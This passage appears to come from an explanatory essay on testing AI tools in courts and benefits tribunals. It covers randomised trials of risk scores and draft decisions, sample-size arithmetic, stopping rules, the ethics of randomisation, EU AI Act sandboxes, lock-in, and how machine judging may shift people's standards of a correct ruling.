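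Ben-Michael and colleagues solve part of the problem by randomising whether the judge sees the score. The figures in this table are invented.

| Out of 1,000 defendants in each group | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Released and came back | 560 | 540 |
| Released and missed court | 140 | 120 |
| Had to pay cash bail | 300 | 340 |

With the score, the judge released 20 fewer people who went on to miss court. Neither column shows how often she made the other possible mistake, demanding bail from someone who would have come back without it. But because the groups are random, each should contain about the same number of people, *N*, who would come back if released. Without the score, she released 560 of them and demanded bail from the other *N* − 560. With the score, she released 540 and demanded bail from *N* − 540. The court therefore knows that the score led to about 20 more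 unnecessary demands for bail, though it doesn't know the total.

If an unnecessary demand is *w* times as bad as releasing someone who misses court, showing the score changes the total harm by

−20 + 20*w*.

The score helps if *w* is less than 1 and does harm if *w* is more than 1. A court has to choose *w* for itself.

Neither group shows what would happen if the score decided alone. However, as D'Amour explains, researchers can run a machine on cases that a human has already decided, whereas they cannot find out what a judge who saw the score would have done in the same case without it. Suppose that in the first group the formula would have required bail from 150 people the judge released. Of these, 100 came back and 50 missed court, so the formula would have made 50 more mistakes than the judge in these cases. It would also have released 80 people from whom she demanded bail, and nobody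 knows how they would have behaved. The formula would have avoided 80 of her mistakes if all of them had come back, or made 80 mistakes that she avoided if none had. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the formula alone would have made somewhere between 30 fewer mistakes than the judge and 130 more.

The second group narrows the range. Suppose the formula recommends release for 630 people in each group. With the score hidden, the judge released 550 of them, and 90 missed court. With the score shown, she released 590, and 505 came back. Since the groups are alike, at least 90 of the 630 in either group would miss court if released, and at least 505 would come back. That leaves 35 people whose behaviour is unknown, instead of 80, so the formula alone would now make between 30 fewer mistakes and 40 more. This range still doesn't show which is better, though in Dane County the ranges were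 narrow enough to show it for some values of *w*.

The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If she tells a defendant that he is predicted to flee, that may itself change what he does. The method also assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't influence her decision in the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible, but a judge could still learn how the formula works.

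### How many claims a trial needs

Suppose drafts would reduce the tribunal's error rate from 10% to 8%. The tribunal wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The number of claims it needs in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The next part of the formula measures how much the error counts would vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the improvement, detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many claims.

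A test with two groups needs 6,400 claims, or about eight months of the tribunal's work. A test of five designs needs 16,000, more than the tribunal hears in a year and a half. Comparing human judges with each of the four alternatives takes even more claims, because each comparison is another chance for a useless design to look good. A simple correction for this raises the total to about 23,000.

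Choosing between two good designs is even harder. Machine decisions with human appeals left 702 errors in 10,000 claims, and confidence routing left 640. The tribunal would need about 25,600 claims in each group, more than five years' worth, to detect that difference.

Someone also has to find the errors. If three panel members each spend half an hour on each of 6,400 files, they will work 9,600 hours, roughly a year's work for six full-time employees. The panel will make mistakes too. If it gives the wrong answer on a random 3% of files, the difference between the groups will look smaller than it is, and the tribunal will need about 4,500 claims in each group instead of 3,200.

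A silent run is much cheaper because the human and the machine answer the same claims. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements can show that one is more accurate. If they disagree on 12% of claims, the tribunal can detect the difference between 10% and 8% with about 2,350 claims, and the panel has to read only the 280 or so on which they disagree. (It should also read a sample of the others, to estimate how many mistakes the two share.)

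The tribunal can also use the silent run to estimate the results of some untried designs. For confidence routing, it takes the machine's answer when the machine's confidence is high and the human's answer otherwise. For a paired decision, it counts the disagreements and asks a second judge to decide a sample of them. These estimates could be a little off, since a judge who gets only hard claims may tire or improve. But the tribunal can use them to discard the worst designs and save its randomised trial for scores and drafts, whose effects depend on how judges react to them.

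The supplier may replace the model before even a short trial ends. The tribunal could require the same version in its contract, but it would then finish with good evidence about a model too outdated to buy. If the model does change, the tribunal can run the new version on all the trial's old claims in a day or so to measure its accuracy, but it can't rerun the judges' work that way. If the new drafts reach the same results with similar reasons, the old findings about the judges are probably still a fair guide. If the drafts are much more persuasive or more often right, the tribunal should test the judges again.

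### Deciding in advance when to stop

A tribunal that checks its results every few weeks and stops as soon as they look good is more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. If it looks five times during a trial of a useless tool and uses the ordinary 5% test each time, it has about a 14% chance of seeing a "significant" difference at least once. It should fix the length of the trial in advance or use a stricter test for early looks.

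The trial also needs a rule for stopping if it is hurting people. Without drafts, the tribunal's judges would wrongly refuse about 62 claimants out of 1,000. The tribunal might decide to stop if, after the first 1,000 claims in each group, the judges with drafts have wrongly refused at least 35 more people than the judges without them. If drafts made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand trials. The panel would have to keep up with the decisions for this to work, because the extra wrongful refusals would continue until it found the gap.

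Evaluators should choose the main measure before anyone sees the results. If a trial records errors, delays, appeals, costs and satisfaction, at least one of them may improve by chance, and the supplier will want to advertise it. Complaints would be a particularly bad main measure for a benefits tribunal. Crootof points out that people challenge a benefits system when it interprets the rules too strictly, so a count of complaints would miss most wrongful payments.

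Courts currently have little guidance on which measure to use when they test a division of labour. *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology* (2026) surveys research on technology in the justice system and finds little evidence that it achieves its aims, and no agreed way to measure its effects. If one court counts reversals on appeal and another counts days saved, neither can learn much from the other's test. Courts that want to share results would need at least one measure in common, such as the percentage of decisions that an independent panel would change.

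Courts should also publish the plan before the trial and the results afterwards, good or bad. A court that has spent money on a tool has a reason to keep quiet if the tool fails, and another court may then buy it. The supplier shouldn't run the evaluation. Re and Solow-Niederman describe a more open approach in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which had independent ethicists examine a child welfare screening tool before adopting it and later published a summary of their analysis. An ethics review can't replace measuring results, but the summary showed the public some of the reasoning behind the decision.

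### May a court toss a coin?

Randomising legal treatment invites the same objection as confidence routing, that it treats like cases differently. Two cleaners with the same claim might get different results because a computer assigned only one of them to the group with drafts.

But courts already assign cases to judges at random, and a court that gives everybody a new tool without testing it first is still experimenting on them, but learns less because it has no comparison group. These are good replies as long as nobody knows which arrangement is better. Once there is strong evidence that one is better, continuing the experiment means knowingly giving some people the worse one. A defendant may also reasonably feel that a judge's honest mistake is different from a mistake he suffered for the sake of research.

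A trial is easiest to defend if it randomises what the judge sees and leaves the decision to the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues designed their method partly for places where the law requires a human to decide. A trial that let a machine decide alone for one group would be much harder to justify. It would be illegal in criminal cases in Virginia, and in the EU it would usually need either a law that allows it or the explicit consent of the person the decision is about.

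Asking for consent can interfere with a trial of scores or drafts, because people who know which group they are in may behave differently. The court could instead announce the trial publicly and explain how it works, but wait until each case ends to tell people which group they were in. This respects people less than asking for their consent, but more than keeping the trial secret.

The tribunal can also repair much of the harm it does. Its panel will reread every claim in the trial, so the tribunal could pay anyone it had wrongly refused. Claimants in the trial would then have a better chance of getting their money than claimants outside it. A bail court can release someone who should never have been in jail, but it can't give him back the month he spent there or the job he lost. Whether a court can undo its mistakes seems a better test of where to experiment than the sum of money involved.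 Someone who misses a rent payment can lose her home, so even a small benefits claim may fail this test if the correction comes too late.

The EU AI Act sets up regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test AI systems for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, following an agreed plan. A developer that follows the plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for harm to others. Outside a sandbox, the Act also allows tests in real conditions of certain high-risk systems, including tools that help judges interpret facts and law. These tests generally require the informed consent of the people they affect, and someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. They may last six months and can be extended for six more.

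The tribunal could barely finish a two-group trial within the extended limit, and it could not finish one with five groups. The consent rule would also limit the trial to volunteers. A sandbox exists mainly to help developers comply with the law and to help regulators understand the technology. It doesn't require a comparison group, so a system could complete one successfully without any evidence that judges decide better with it.

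### Going back afterwards

An experiment with an expiry date is safe only if the court can return to its old procedures when the date arrives. Crootof worries that technological-legal lock-in may prevent this. Once a court has built its procedures around a program, habit and bureaucratic inertia make them hard to change, and companies that profit from the program will lobby to keep it. A program can also influence people without their noticing. If the tribunal's online form has no box for explaining a short shift, claimants and judges may come to think the explanation doesn't matter.

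A human judge may not correct this. Crootof expects courts to use human discretion mainly for exceptional cases, but when society changes, the unfair results become common and stop looking exceptional. She therefore wants frequent updates, some form of planned replacement, and a budget for both. Volokh has suggested replacing AI judges every three years to keep up with changing attitudes.

Who writes the first version also matters. Crootof reports that in the experiment with New York's speed limits, programmers told to follow the letter of the law wrote programs that issued an average of about 498 tickets, while those told to follow its intent wrote programs that issued an average of 1.5 for the same driving. If a city had adopted one of these programs, drivers might have come to regard that program's version as the law.

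Lock-in can be useful, because a society may want to protect some rules from later temptation. Crootof compares this to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. A tribunal could build in a rule that no one loses a claim without a human hearing, which a future government looking for savings would find hard to remove. But lock-in would also protect a bad rule, and today's legislature would be binding people who never voted for that legislature.

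With a language model, staffing is a bigger obstacle to going back than the code, which may be the smallest. If each judge decides 1,600 claims a year, the tribunal needs about six judges to hear all 10,000 claims and only two or three under confidence routing. If it lets the others go during the trial, nobody will be available to hear 6,000 claims a year when the expiry date comes, and the tribunal will probably renew the machine whatever the results show. To keep its choice open, it has to keep employing judges it doesn't currently need, which uses up the savings that made the machine attractive.

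Suppliers have their own reasons to hurry. Re and Solow-Niederman argue that promising future improvements helps companies get their products adopted, after which they have little incentive to keep those promises. A court could hold back part of the payment until it has tested the system, and require the supplier to return the court's data in a format that other software can read.

American sentencing shows that a legal system can restore judges' discretion after almost two decades. The federal sentencing guidelines, an early form of codified justice, bound judges from 1987 until the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker* in 2005. But judges must still start by calculating the range the guidelines recommend, which suggests that codified justice can remain a starting point even after it stops being compulsory. The guidelines are written rules, so their history doesn't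 settle how hard it would be to remove a machine.

### When the measure changes too

Re and Solow-Niederman argue that testing faces a deeper obstacle, because using AI judges will change what people want from a court and therefore the standard they use to judge the experiment. According to Jotwell, they distinguish two models of how law and technology interact. In "Rule Updating", the law changes its rules in response to a new technology. In "Value Updating", the law and the technology change each other, so people may come to prefer the kind of justice that machines are good at providing.

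Suppose that 200 of the tribunal's 800 machine errors are refusals of people like the cleaner, who worked for an hour or two while ill. The first panel thinks she should get her money. After five years of drafts that refuse such claims, lawyers have stopped arguing that these people should be paid, new judges have never heard the argument, and a new panel thinks the refusals are correct. The machine's error count falls from 800 to 600, although its answers haven't changed. A judge who still pays such claimants is now marked wrong more often.

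No study seems to have followed a court for long enough to find out whether machine judges change people's idea of a good result. The fairness experiments by Chen and colleagues recorded people's opinions at one time, and most of those people had no experience of machine judges. Acceptance of IVF grew quickly, which shows that attitudes to a technology can change, but not that the technology changed people's idea of a good result. Football might provide an answer sooner than the courts, because video review has already made fans and players used to exact rulings on some questions. According to Jotwell, it is too soon to say whether this is good for the game.

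Before trying out the machine, a court could at least collect evidence by asking judges, lawyers and members of the public to decide a fixed set of invented claims, including some where mercy and the strict rule point in different directions. It could repeat this every year with new people, both there and at a similar court that doesn't use the machine. If opinions became stricter only where the machine was in use, that would support Re and Solow-Niederman. If they changed in the same way at both courts, something else would be the more likely cause.

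The tribunal would still have to decide which panel to believe. Keeping the first panel's answers as the permanent standard would stop the machine from improving its score by changing people's minds. It would also keep treating one year's opinions as correct, even if people later had sound reasons to prefer more consistent rulings. Scoring the machine by both panels' answers would at least show how much of its apparent improvement came from better decisions and how much from a change in what people count as an error.
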